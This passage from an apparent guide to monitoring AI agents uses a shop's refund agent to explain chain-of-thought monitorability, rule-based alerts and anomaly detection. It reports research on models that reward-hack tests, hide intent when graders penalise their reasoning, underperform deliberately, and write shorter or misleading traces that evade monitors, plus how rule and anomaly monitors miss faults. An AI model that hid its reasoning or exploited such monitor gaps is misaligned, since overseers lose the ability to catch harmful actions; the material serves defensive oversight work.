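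A trace can be useful without being completely faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the reasoning to tell that a model is taking a dangerous action. If the refund agent writes "the email tells me to refund everything" and leaves out the rest of its thinking, the trace is incomplete, but the shop can still use it to catch the problem.

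This works, the paper argues, only if any harmful action that requires reasoning leaves the incriminating part of that reasoning in readable form. The condition covers only actions that *require* reasoning, which matters a great deal for simple agents. A model may need pages of text to plan a network intrusion but hardly any to refund $180 instead of $20. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also cites evidence that models can settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. The shop should therefore expect its traces to reveal less about easy decisions than about long, difficult ones.

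### How much reasoning adds to detection

The best-known early measurement comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning had a recall (the share of cheating sessions it flagged) of 95%, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions.

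OpenAI has since built a wider set of tests, which the Astra system card describes. A model performs a task, and a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first one did. The tests come in three types, and each has a counterpart at the shop:

| Type of test | Question for the monitor | Counterpart at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Did a change that the testers introduced, such as a hint, influence the answer? | Did a delivery note change the refund? |
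| Process | Which steps did the model take to reach its solution? | Did the agent apply the policy on damaged items or the one on late parcels? |
| Outcome property | Does the result have a certain property, such as a cheat in the code? | Did the agent refund more than the complaint justified? |

The score, called g-mean², combines recall with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that a monitor flags:

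g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

The score is the monitor's recall multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate, so a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A monitor that flags every session has perfect recall but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags sessions at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

OpenAI gave the monitor the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the actions, and their scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run their internal layers several times before writing each piece of text, and monitors that saw only the actions again scored much lower. In several examples from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a much smaller model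 than OpenAI's, extra loops led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced them, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation and the reasoning still made the link to the cue explicit.

Reading the model's reasoning helps a monitor more with some kinds of trouble than others. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to catch without it. If the refund agent tried to delete the order database, the attempt alone would be enough evidence. Reasoning helps more when an honest mistake and a deliberate act look the same. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which looks from the outside like a model that lacks the ability. Most of the shop's wrong refunds would be ambiguous in this way.

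### Why OpenAI keeps reasoning away from graders

Developers train reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another language model.

A grader that reads the reasoning and deducts points for bad intentions can teach the model to hide them, because the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving without writing about it. Baker and colleagues tried this penalty with their cheating model. Under strong pressure, it learned to hide its intent and continued to cheat at a high rate, so the monitor lost much of its value.

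OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it hasn't always succeeded. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI concluded that this had not significantly reduced monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. According to the review, Anthropic had also exposed reasoning to graders, in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models. These accidents suggest that limited exposure doesn't necessarily make reasoning useless for monitoring, but they also show that a customer can't treat a provider's policy as proof of how it trained a given model.

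The same problem could arise if the shop retrains its agent until suspicious reasoning disappears. The agent may still make the same wrong refunds, but with reasoning that looks innocent. IMDA's advice to use monitoring findings in training is sound for tool calls, but it would be safer for the shop to train only on corrected refunds and not score the reasoning.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

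In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported the fairly reassuring finding that models could rarely shape their reasoning on request. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking did so in only 0.3% of long traces. Most of the models in the accompanying study stayed below 10%, and further reinforcement learning reduced their control.

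Six months later, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, describes Astra as better able than GPT-5.6 Sol to control its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. When testers explicitly told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and in its tests Astra was also more likely than Sol to respect safety and security limits.

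The tests without any such instruction are more relevant to ordinary customers. Most of the decline in those tests came from Astra writing shorter traces, sometimes empty ones, which often omitted the evidence the monitor needed. When the system card compares traces of similar length, much of the gap closes as the traces get longer. However, the gap persisted in a test with health questions. Information about the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of that opinion. In some programming tasks, Astra presented a workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol had more openly described it as a way around a restriction.

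Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because in some tests Astra acknowledged influences more often in its final answers. But in another test, in which both models leaked confidential figures, Astra's score rose because it hid them less skilfully. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally scored lower with Astra than with Sol, so the better evidence from actions did not make up for the loss of evidence from reasoning.

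The cause of the drop is disputed. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of reasoning was involved, and its staff attribute the drop mainly to greater capability. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* finds the drop too large for greater capability alone to explain. It suggests that the training data may now include many descriptions of how laboratories monitor reasoning. It also points to Astra's use of recurrent depth, a looped design that lets a model do more work without writing it down. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's design than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until reasoning became completely opaque.

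If OpenAI is right about capability, the problem is harder to fix, because avoiding bad training practices won't be enough to preserve the signal. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, reported in the system card, fit this explanation. They suggest that, without written reasoning, Astra can complete mathematical tasks that take people about ten times as long as the ones Sol could complete. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

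### A rich signal that may not last

This evidence supports two positions. The first is that reasoning is the richest early signal an operator can get, because it appears before the action, it can reveal intent, and monitors that read it have repeatedly outperformed those that don't. OpenAI still relies on it heavily. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system, published in October 2026, that examines reasoning, tool use and measurements of the model's internal activity.

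Others argue that training can erode this signal, whether or not anyone intends it. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has since written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it.

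These positions agree about the present more than they seem to, but differ on how long the signal will last and how much operators should rely on it. The experiments support using the model's reasoning to flag a session as suspicious, but give much weaker support for using it to clear one.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose the shop makes 80,000 refunds a day, 100 of them involve a deliberate shortcut, and the traces reveal 60 of those with no false alarms. The other 79,940 refunds have clean traces, but 40 of them also involve a shortcut, so a clean trace lowers the chance of one from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 2,000. If a new model's traces reveal only 20 of the 100, the chance after a clean trace is about 1 in 1,000, which is little better than not reading the trace. The 20 refunds they reveal would each still be worth investigating.

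This loss would be easy to miss, because alerts from reasoning would fall from 60 to 20 a day and the agent would appear to have improved. The shop can guard against this by tracking the length of its traces and the share that are empty, and by continuing its regular audits of sampled refunds.

### If the shop sees only summaries

The monitors in these experiments read raw reasoning. An operator who can see only summaries should treat the monitors' scores as a rough upper limit on the performance to expect, because a summary can leave out a crucial sentence.

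If reasoning is the most informative signal, the shop's logs are missing a lot of useful information. The shop could ask its provider for fuller access to the reasoning, or use an open-weight model for sessions that involve large payments and keep the raw traces. OpenAI has published datasets and code for many of its monitorability tests, which would help the shop compare candidate models. But if an open-weight model makes more mistakes with refunds, those mistakes could cost the shop more than the better record is worth.

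The provider may also read the raw text on the shop's behalf. OpenAI now monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour. This gives some protection against an agent that deceives its operator or exceeds its permissions. It is much less likely to catch an agent that misreads the refund policy, because that mistake involves no bad intent and OpenAI doesn't have the shop's payment receipts.

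If the signal is weakening, having only summaries is less of a handicap, because raw traces would lose value too. The shop would then do better to collect records it can check without relying on the model to report its reasoning accurately. For example, it could require two more arguments in every issue_refund call, the damaged item and the policy clause that applies. In the mug session, the agent would have had to enter "mug" next to $180, and a simple program could have compared that amount with the item's price. These fields wouldn't reveal the model's reasoning, since models in the March study succeeded in controlling their final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, far more often than they controlled their reasoning. The fields are useful because the shop can check them against its own data.

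The shop can also measure how much its summaries leave out. In a copy of the system that makes no real payments, it could run 200 sessions with a delivery note that asks for a refund of the whole order, and the same 200 without the note. Suppose whole-order refunds rise from 4 without the note to 54 with it, so the note caused about 50 of them. If the summaries mention the note in 20 of those 54 sessions, they mention it in at most about 40% of the cases where it made the difference. The shop should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or the way summaries are written, since either change could alter the result even if the agent itself stays the same.

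## Alerts triggered by fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that an engineer writes in advance and a program checks the same way every time, such as "the refund exceeds the order total". Fixed rules are the simplest of the three alert methods in Singapore's framework. They mostly use tool-call records, so they keep working when a model writes down less of its reasoning. They are also easy to explain to an auditor, because every alert includes the condition and the record that met it.

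### Five kinds of rule

The shop might use all of these, with illustrative limits:

| Kind of rule | When the refund agent triggers an alert | What the monitor has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event | It requests a refund on another customer's order | Nothing |
| Rate | One instance makes too many refunds within five minutes | Times of recent refunds |
| Spending cap | One customer receives more than $500 in 30 days | A running total for each customer |
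| Required order of steps | It refunds more than $100 before a manager has approved | Whether an unused approval exists |
| Missing event | No payment receipt arrives within ten minutes of a refund | Refunds that still lack a receipt |

Rules that need a memory of past actions can fail if the program updates that memory too late. Suppose a customer who has already received $450 chats with two instances at once and asks each for $40. If both instances read the total before either payment is added, each finds that $40 fits under the $500 cap, and the customer ends up with $530. To prevent this, the gateway should add each amount to the total before it passes on the payment, and subtract it again if the payment fails.

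The shop needs both a rate limit and a cap on the total refunded, because one $5,000 refund barely changes the count and fifty $1 refunds barely change the total. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends limiting the rate of actions and the cumulative cost, over both short bursts and longer rolling periods.

### Counting refunds in a sliding window

To count the refunds of the last five minutes, the monitor keeps a queue of times for each instance. Whenever an instance calls issue_refund, the monitor takes these steps:

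1. Note the time of the call, t.
2. Delete every time in that instance's queue that is earlier than t minus 300 seconds.
3. Add t to the queue.
4. If the queue now holds exactly as many times as the limit, raise an alert.

The word "exactly" keeps each further refund in the same burst from triggering a new alert. The window is a sliding one, meaning that its start moves with each call. A simpler counter that resets every five minutes is easier to evade. If an instance makes six refunds at 10:04 and six more at 10:06, a counter that resets at 10:05 only reaches six in each period, while the sliding count reaches 12.

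### Choosing the limit

Suppose that in a quiet month each instance makes on average 2 refunds per five minutes, or 57,600 a day across the shop. A week has 2,016 five-minute windows, so 100 instances produce 201,600 of them. If refunds arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number in a window follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m, the chance of exactly k refunds is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

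For m = 2, the chances of 10, 11, 12 and more refunds add up to about 0.0000465. Multiplied by 201,600 windows, that gives about 9 alerts a week with nothing wrong. The same calculation for other limits gives the third column of this table:

| Alert at | Chance in one window | False alerts a week, separate windows | False alerts a week, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 refunds | 1 in 21,500 | 9 | 77 |
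| 11 refunds | 1 in 120,000 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 12 refunds | 1 in 730,000 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 13 refunds | 1 in 4.8 million | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The last column is higher because a sliding window also catches bursts that straddle two separate windows. The sliding count reaches 12 whenever a refund arrives and the five minutes before it contain exactly 11. This has a probability of P(11), about 0.0000069, so with 403,200 refunds a week it happens about 2.8 times a week. An engineer who calculated the limit for separate windows but installed a sliding window would get about ten times as many alerts as expected.

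Both columns are too optimistic for a real shop because refunds come in bursts. If a courier drops a pallet, for example, dozens of customers may complain within the same hour. Suppose 5% of windows are busy and average 6 refunds, while the rest average about 1.8. The overall average is still 2, but an alert at 12 in separate windows would go off about 200 times a week instead of 0.3. Engineers can check for bursts by comparing the variance of the counts with their mean. The two are equal in a Poisson model. In this example the variance is 2.8, so false alerts can increase several hundredfold even when the variance is only modestly above the mean.

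Replaying real records is a safer way to set the limit. The shop could run the algorithm over eight weeks of past refunds, excluding known incidents, and count the alerts that each limit would have raised. If a limit of 18 raises eight alerts, the shop can expect about one a week, although with so few alerts the true rate could be from about 0.4 to 2 a week. The shop should then test the chosen limit on different weeks. The acceptable number of alerts depends on how many its staff can investigate.

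A limit high enough to avoid false alerts in busy hours may be too high to catch a real fault. An instance stuck in a loop that repeats the same refund every 30 seconds adds only about ten to the count, so a limit of 18 would usually miss it. Lowering the limit would bring back the false alerts. It would be better to count refunds per order as well, which would expose the loop at the second payment.

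### Requiring steps in the right order

A count can't express the rule that a refund above $100 needs a manager's approval first. A finite-state machine can. This is a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when certain events occur. The shop could run one for each order:

| Current state | After a manager approves | After a refund of up to $100 | After a refund above $100 |
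|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Approved | No approval | Violation |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | No approval |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

All other events leave the state unchanged. A large refund moves the machine from "Approved" back to "No approval", so each approval covers only one payment. In this invented session, a customer reports a broken coffee machine:

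| Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Agent calls look_up_order: coffee machine $160 | No approval |
| Manager approves a refund of $160 | Approved |
| Agent calls issue_refund for $160 | No approval |
| Customer asks where the money is | No approval |
| Agent calls issue_refund for $160 again | Violation |

If the gateway checks the machine before passing on a call, it can block the second payment. It would have blocked the $180 refund for the mug too. The program also has to compare the amounts, or an approval for $160 would cover a refund of $1,600.

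### How well rules with a memory work

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this kind on agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. A language model translates a skill's written instructions into formal rules. A conventional solver, rather than the model, then checks whether the agent's run breaks any of them.

VIGIL's rule language includes forms for rules that forbid an event, require an earlier step or require a later one. The form for an earlier step is looser than the shop's machine, because one approval would allow any number of later refunds. The shop would have to add a rule in another of VIGIL's forms to forbid a second large refund until a new approval arrives.

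The team labelled 152 runs by hand and compared VIGIL with three alternatives:

| System | What it checks | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | The whole run, against formal rules | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | The whole run, without formal rules | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | Each call, against a list of permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | Each call, against rules for that action | 34 | 12 |

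Most of VIGIL's advantage comes from violations that depend on earlier steps. On two other benchmarks, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, it beat the next-best system by less than half a point out of 100 on a score that combines recall with precision (the share of alerts that are about real violations). The 152 runs were also relatively clear cases, because the team discarded those with ambiguous instructions or too little evidence. A false-alert rate of 8 in 80 harmless runs is high for a busy operator, and would give the shop about 20,000 false alerts a day.

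The team then ran VIGIL on 216 runs of skills from real suppliers, using stand-ins for the outside programs to prevent harm. It raised 44 alerts, and the team confirmed 34. In one case, NVIDIA's instructions for running jobs on shared computers set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting expensive jobs after they failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. In another case, instructions from Databricks required the agent to stop if a program was out of date, but the agent carried on after the version check failed.

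*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) tests a monitor called C-Trace on four agents, including a shop assistant that can issue refunds and send marketing emails. The monitor enforces four rules based on European data protection law. One of them, a step-order rule, forbids the agent from sending a marketing email unless the customer has already consented. A message from the customer saying "I already consented yesterday" does not satisfy the rule, because only the shop's consent system can create a consent record. The shop's approval rule needs the same protection, because otherwise a customer could satisfy it by claiming that a manager had agreed.

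The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and the researchers set them up to carry out requests without refusing. Without a monitor, the shop assistant broke the consent rule in all 100 attack conversations designed to make it do so. Microsoft's Presidio, which looks for personal data in individual messages and calls, let 98% of these attacks through because an email address looks the same with or without consent. C-Trace let none through and raised no false alarms on harmless conversations.

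That perfect score is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in real use, because it depends on the monitor correctly identifying the personal data in every event. Kahani and colleagues say that it tests the logic of the rules and is not a guarantee for deployment. When they made the monitor overlook 10% of the data categories, it missed up to 12% of the violations. When they made it detect categories that weren't there at the same rate, it flagged up to 16% of harmless conversations, with the worst result for the shop assistant.

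VIGIL similarly depends on the detail in its input. When Li and colleagues removed the details of commands, such as which file a script would delete, recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. A team's own rules would lack similar details under OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out tool arguments. VIGIL also missed a violation inside a script that created an archive and deleted the original without the required check. The trace showed one call to the script and none of the steps inside it.

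VIGIL's false alarms had a different cause. In one, the instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model left the word "bulk" out of the rule, so VIGIL flagged an ordinary change to one appointment. A person should therefore read any model-drafted rule before the rule can block payments.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem for either kind of check. C-Trace took a median of about two millionths of a second per event. VIGIL averaged 4.4 seconds per run, but translating the instructions took about 4 of those seconds, and an operator can store and reuse the translation.

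### When an expected event is missing

A missing event can't trigger a program, so the monitor needs a timer. When the agent issues a refund, the monitor adds the refund to a list with a deadline for the receipt. It removes the entry when the receipt arrives, and once a minute it checks the list for entries past their deadline.

An overdue entry may mean that the shop never paid, but it may also mean that the receipt system was down. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, separates these possibilities by asking both whether a matching record exists and whether the monitor was in a position to see one. The answers lead to four states, shown here for a refund of $35:

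| State | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A matching record exists | A receipt for $35 arrives in time |
| Unobserved | No match exists, although the monitor could have seen one | The receipt feed worked throughout, but no receipt arrived |
| Violated | Reliable records show something that breaks the rule | The receipt is for $53 |
| Unknown | The monitor can't tell | The feed failed for four minutes, or two sources disagree |

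An event counts as "unobserved" only if every required source was running and recording that type of event, with no known gap, and the identities and clock times are clear enough to match. Even then, the event may still have happened. For instance, a manager might have approved a refund by telephone.

The states call for different responses. At the shop, someone should investigate a payment if its receipt is unobserved, while a sudden rise in unknown receipts is a reason to repair the receipt feed. If a receipt arrives late, the monitor changes the state but keeps the earlier one on record, so that a reviewer can later see what information the monitor had at the time.

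Brömme also defines a ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number that were due. If 1,000 receipts are due and the monitor classes 985 as observed, 4 as unobserved, 1 as violated and 10 as unknown, the ratio is 98.5%. The shop should still report the other three numbers separately, because 15 wrong payments would give the same ratio.

VIGIL instead treats the recorded trace as complete, so a missing approval record counts as a missing approval. This is safer for checks before a payment, because wrongly blocking a refund delays the customer, while wrongly paying one loses the shop money. Brömme's four states are more useful for checks afterwards, because a broken feed would otherwise look like thousands of missing payments. However, Brömme's paper reports no implementation or test, so nobody yet knows how often a working system would return "unknown".

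### Where fixed rules fail

A fixed rule can catch only the faults its author thought of. The $100 approval rule, for example, would allow an $80 refund for the $20 mug. No rule about payments would have caught the gym-booking agent that removed someone from a waitlist. Its operator would have needed a rule about other people's bookings. The shop can add a rule after each incident, but the new rule will catch only faults of the same type.

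**Harm spread over many sessions.** VIGIL and C-Trace check one run or session at a time. Suppose a fraudster opens 500 accounts and claims $40 on each over a week. Every refund is below the approval limit, every customer is below the cap, and 500 extra refunds among the week's 403,200 barely affect the rate. The shop loses $20,000 without an alert. It could add up refunds by delivery address or bank account, but a careful fraudster will vary those too. A small mistake by the agent can be just as hard to spot. If the agent overpays by $5 in 5% of its 57,600 daily refunds, the shop loses $14,400 a day.

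**Stale limits.** A limit reflects how the agent behaved when someone set it. Suppose the shop uses a sliding limit of 13, and a new prompt makes the agent issue a separate refund for each damaged item. The average rises from 2 to 3 refunds per five minutes, although the shop pays out no more money. Under the Poisson model, false alerts increase from one every two weeks to about 33 a week, and the staff may start ignoring them.

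A change in the other direction is harder to notice. If a new model asks for a photo before most refunds and the average falls to 1, the alerts stop, and a faulty instance can go further above the average before it reaches the limit. A new model may also lack a safeguard that nobody had written down as a rule. Kahani and colleagues point out that a single update can remove refusals that a system implicitly relied on.

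The shop can reduce this problem by recording, with each limit, the versions of the model, prompt and tools on which it was measured. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) similarly tie an agent's approval to one specific version, and generate test cases just above and below each numerical threshold. For the approval rule, the shop could test refunds of $99.99, $100 and $100.01 after every change. These tests show whether the rule still works as written, but not whether $100 is still a sensible limit. To check the limit itself, the shop has to replay recent traffic again or use a monitor that learns what normal behaviour looks like.

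## Alerts from statistical anomaly detection

Statistical anomaly detection measures how far a session differs from past sessions, so nobody has to foresee the fault. But an alert means only that a session is unusual, and someone still has to find out whether it is harmful. The shop would describe each session with numbers, learn from past sessions what is normal, score each new session against that baseline, and choose the score at which to raise an alert.

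### Choosing what to measure

The numbers that describe a session are its features. For the refund agent, they might include these:

| Feature | Example at the shop | Trouble it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool mix | One look-up, one refund, one email | An agent that looks up dozens of orders for one customer |
| Tool order | Refund first, then confirmation | A skipped or reversed step |
| Arguments | Refund as a share of the order total | Unusually generous refunds |
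| Cost | Tokens used and seconds taken | A loop |
| Destinations | Email addresses and bank accounts | Data or money going somewhere new |

A monitor can calculate some of these from metadata, such as tool names and response length. Others require the content of the calls, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Content matters because attacks on tool calls mostly change what the calls contain and leave their outward pattern alone. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detection from metadata and from content on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from the RAS-Eval benchmark. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Metadata alone reached about 0.64, while features based on the text of arguments and responses reached 0.89.

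With metadata, the result rose to 0.90 when the training and test sessions shared the same tasks, because the detector had learned to recognise tasks instead of attacks. The content result may also be somewhat inflated. The harmless sessions came from eight models, but the attacks all targeted one, so a detector could have learned to recognise some of that model's typical behaviour. Even so, a shop that wants to detect manipulated refunds should not rely on tool names and timings.

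### Scoring the order of tool calls

A simple baseline for tool order is a count of how often each step follows another. Suppose that in a month of the shop's records, 60% of sessions start with look_up_order. After a look-up, the agent issues a refund 50% of the time, and after a refund it sends a confirmation email 40% of the time (otherwise it confirms in the chat). It sends an email straight after a look-up only 0.2% of the time, and issues a refund straight after an email only 1% of the time.

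The score of a session with n steps is:

score = (1/n) × Σ −ln P(next tool given last tool)

A step that always happens adds zero, and rarer steps add more. With these illustrative figures, two sessions compare as follows:

| Step | Usual session | P | −ln P | Odd session | P | −ln P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look_up_order | 0.6 | 0.51 | look_up_order | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 2 | issue_refund | 0.5 | 0.69 | send_email | 0.002 | 6.21 |
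| 3 | send_email | 0.4 | 0.92 | issue_refund | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Mean | | | 0.71 | | | 3.78 |

Both sessions use the same three tools once each, so counting tool calls couldn't distinguish them. In the anomalous session, the customer received a confirmation before the shop had paid.

The formula needs two adjustments. A step that never occurred in the baseline has a probability of zero, which makes the score infinite, so engineers usually add one to every count. After 100,000 look-ups with four possible next steps, an unseen step then has a probability of about 1 in 100,000 and a value of 11.5. The mean also hides odd steps in long sessions. If the same two odd steps occur among 18 ordinary ones with a value of 0.71 each, the score is only 1.18, so the shop should also keep the highest single value, which is still 6.21.

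The session with the $180 refund for the broken mug also scores 0.71, because it followed the usual path.

### Setting the cut-off

To set the cut-off, the shop takes harmless sessions from a later week than the baseline and sorts them by score. If it is willing to flag 0.1% of harmless sessions, it puts the cut-off at the score that 0.1% of them reach. In a sample of 10,000 sessions, that is the tenth-highest score. At 200,000 sessions a day, the shop should expect about 200 false alerts.

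Ten sessions are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%, or about 100 to 340 false alerts a day. A sample of 100,000 sessions would narrow the range to about 160 to 240. False alert rates also add up across features, so if the shop gives each of five features its own 0.1% cut-off, it may flag up to 0.5% of harmless sessions, or 1,000 a day.

### What each family of methods can catch

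The sequence score covers only tool order. Other methods combine many features, and they differ in the kind of oddity they find:

| Method | What raises the score | Good at catching | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a mean | A value many standard deviations from the average | Extreme costs, amounts or numbers of calls | Odd combinations of ordinary values |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts are enough to separate the session from the rest | Rare combinations of features | Small changes within the normal range |
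| Reconstruction error | A model trained on normal sessions rebuilds this one badly | Broken patterns among features or steps | Harmful sessions that follow a normal pattern |
| Interaction graph | Agents, tools or messages connect in an unexpected way | Faults that spread over several agents | Harmful content on a normal route |

Distance from the mean is the easiest method to explain. If sessions average three tool calls with a standard deviation of one, a session with nine calls is six standard deviations above the mean. Mahalanobis distance refines this method by accounting for features that normally rise together. If the price of the damaged item is one of the features, a $160 refund counts as ordinary for a coffee machine but odd for a mug.

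*AegisUI* (2026), which looks for attacks hidden in the user interfaces that agents generate, tested the next two methods, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. The isolation forest used 300 decision trees to split the data at random. It missed manipulative screens in which only one or two button labels had changed, because their features still fell among those of harmless screens. The autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, compressed 18 features into a layer of eight units. With four units, it rebuilt even harmless screens so badly that no cut-off was useful.

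### Results on labelled agent traces

The newest tests use traces that researchers have labelled as normal or abnormal. The first four rows of this table come from *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), which compares detectors on 1,000 good traces and 836 that GPT-5 spoiled by inserting one to three wrong steps. The other rows come from *TraceAegis*, for which Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents, one that directs patients to clinics and one that handles purchasing.

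| Study | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Trajectory Guard, which reads steps in order | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Advani | Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Advani | One-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal data | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Advani | Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 alone, clinic | 0.94 | 0.78 |
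| Liu and colleagues | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 alone, purchasing | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The isolation forest did no better than chance. About 46% of the traces were abnormal, so flagging at random would have given a precision of 0.46. Advani attributes the poor result to all three standard methods using an average of the steps, which dilutes any single abnormal step. Yet Zavrak's best results, an AUROC of 0.975, came from tree-based classifiers that also used pooled steps. Those classifiers probably did better because they learned from labelled attacks which content to look for. An organization with no record of past attacks can't train them that way.

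Trajectory Guard compares a trace with its task and tries to rebuild the sequence of steps. It works less well on long traces. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 0.96 for traces of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more.

TraceAegis learns the order of tool calls from past traces. A language model then summarises the conditions that went with each sequence. For example, it might learn from many patient visits that knee or arm pain leads to the orthopaedic department. TraceAegis flags a new trace if its order is unfamiliar or its conditions don't fit. At the shop, the same method could learn that a damaged mug goes with a refund of about $20. But TraceAegis reads only tool calls, so this would work only if the issue_refund call named the damaged item.

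These numbers come from favourable conditions. Researchers created most of the anomalies themselves, and *TrajAD* (2026) also builds its test set by altering good traces, so real faults may look different. Trajectory Guard flagged 92% of 184 failure logs from real multi-agent systems, but that set contained no normal traces, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. In an exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted sequence attacks, again without a reported false-positive rate.

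In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets. Live traffic will contain far fewer, so precision will be much lower. They also trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. Every detector did about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52), although one of the same designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. A vendor's published score is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on an operator's own sessions.

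### Slow changes across all sessions

Scoring sessions one at a time won't reveal a small change that affects all of them. The agent that overpays by $5 in 5% of its 57,600 daily refunds raises the average refund by only $0.25. If refunds have a standard deviation of $40, chance alone moves the daily average by about $0.17 (40 / √57,600), so a single day's average is weak evidence of a problem. Chance moves the weekly average by only about $0.06, roughly a quarter of the $0.25 rise. The rise could also occur because customers bought more expensive items that week, but comparing each refund with the price of the damaged item would remove most of that doubt.

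*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for supervising agents while they run, proposes a way to detect such drift. The monitor keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because an agent may properly behave differently when its goal changes. It compares recent behaviour with the baseline for the current goal, using a Mann-Whitney test for quantities such as response time and Jensen-Shannon divergence for proportions such as the mix of tools used.

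Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the old proportions P and the new ones Q with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of proportions is 0 when they are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap. Suppose the calls made by a shop's refund agent used to be 50% look-ups, 25% refunds and 25% emails, and are now 50%, 35% and 15%. The divergence compares each set with their average (50%, 30% and 20%) and comes to about 0.01. If ordinary weeks differ by 0.0005, even this small value is 20 times the usual variation. The shop has to measure that variation itself to set an alert threshold, because the formula doesn't provide one.

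MI9's reported detection rate is 99.81% across 1,033 synthetic scenarios. This figure covers the whole framework, including its permission checks and step-order rules, so it doesn't measure how well the drift detector works on its own. Gemini models wrote both the scenarios and the logs that the researchers scored. The published "false positive rate" is the share of all detections that were false alarms, rather than the share of harmless cases that were flagged, so it can't be used to predict the number of alerts in ordinary traffic.

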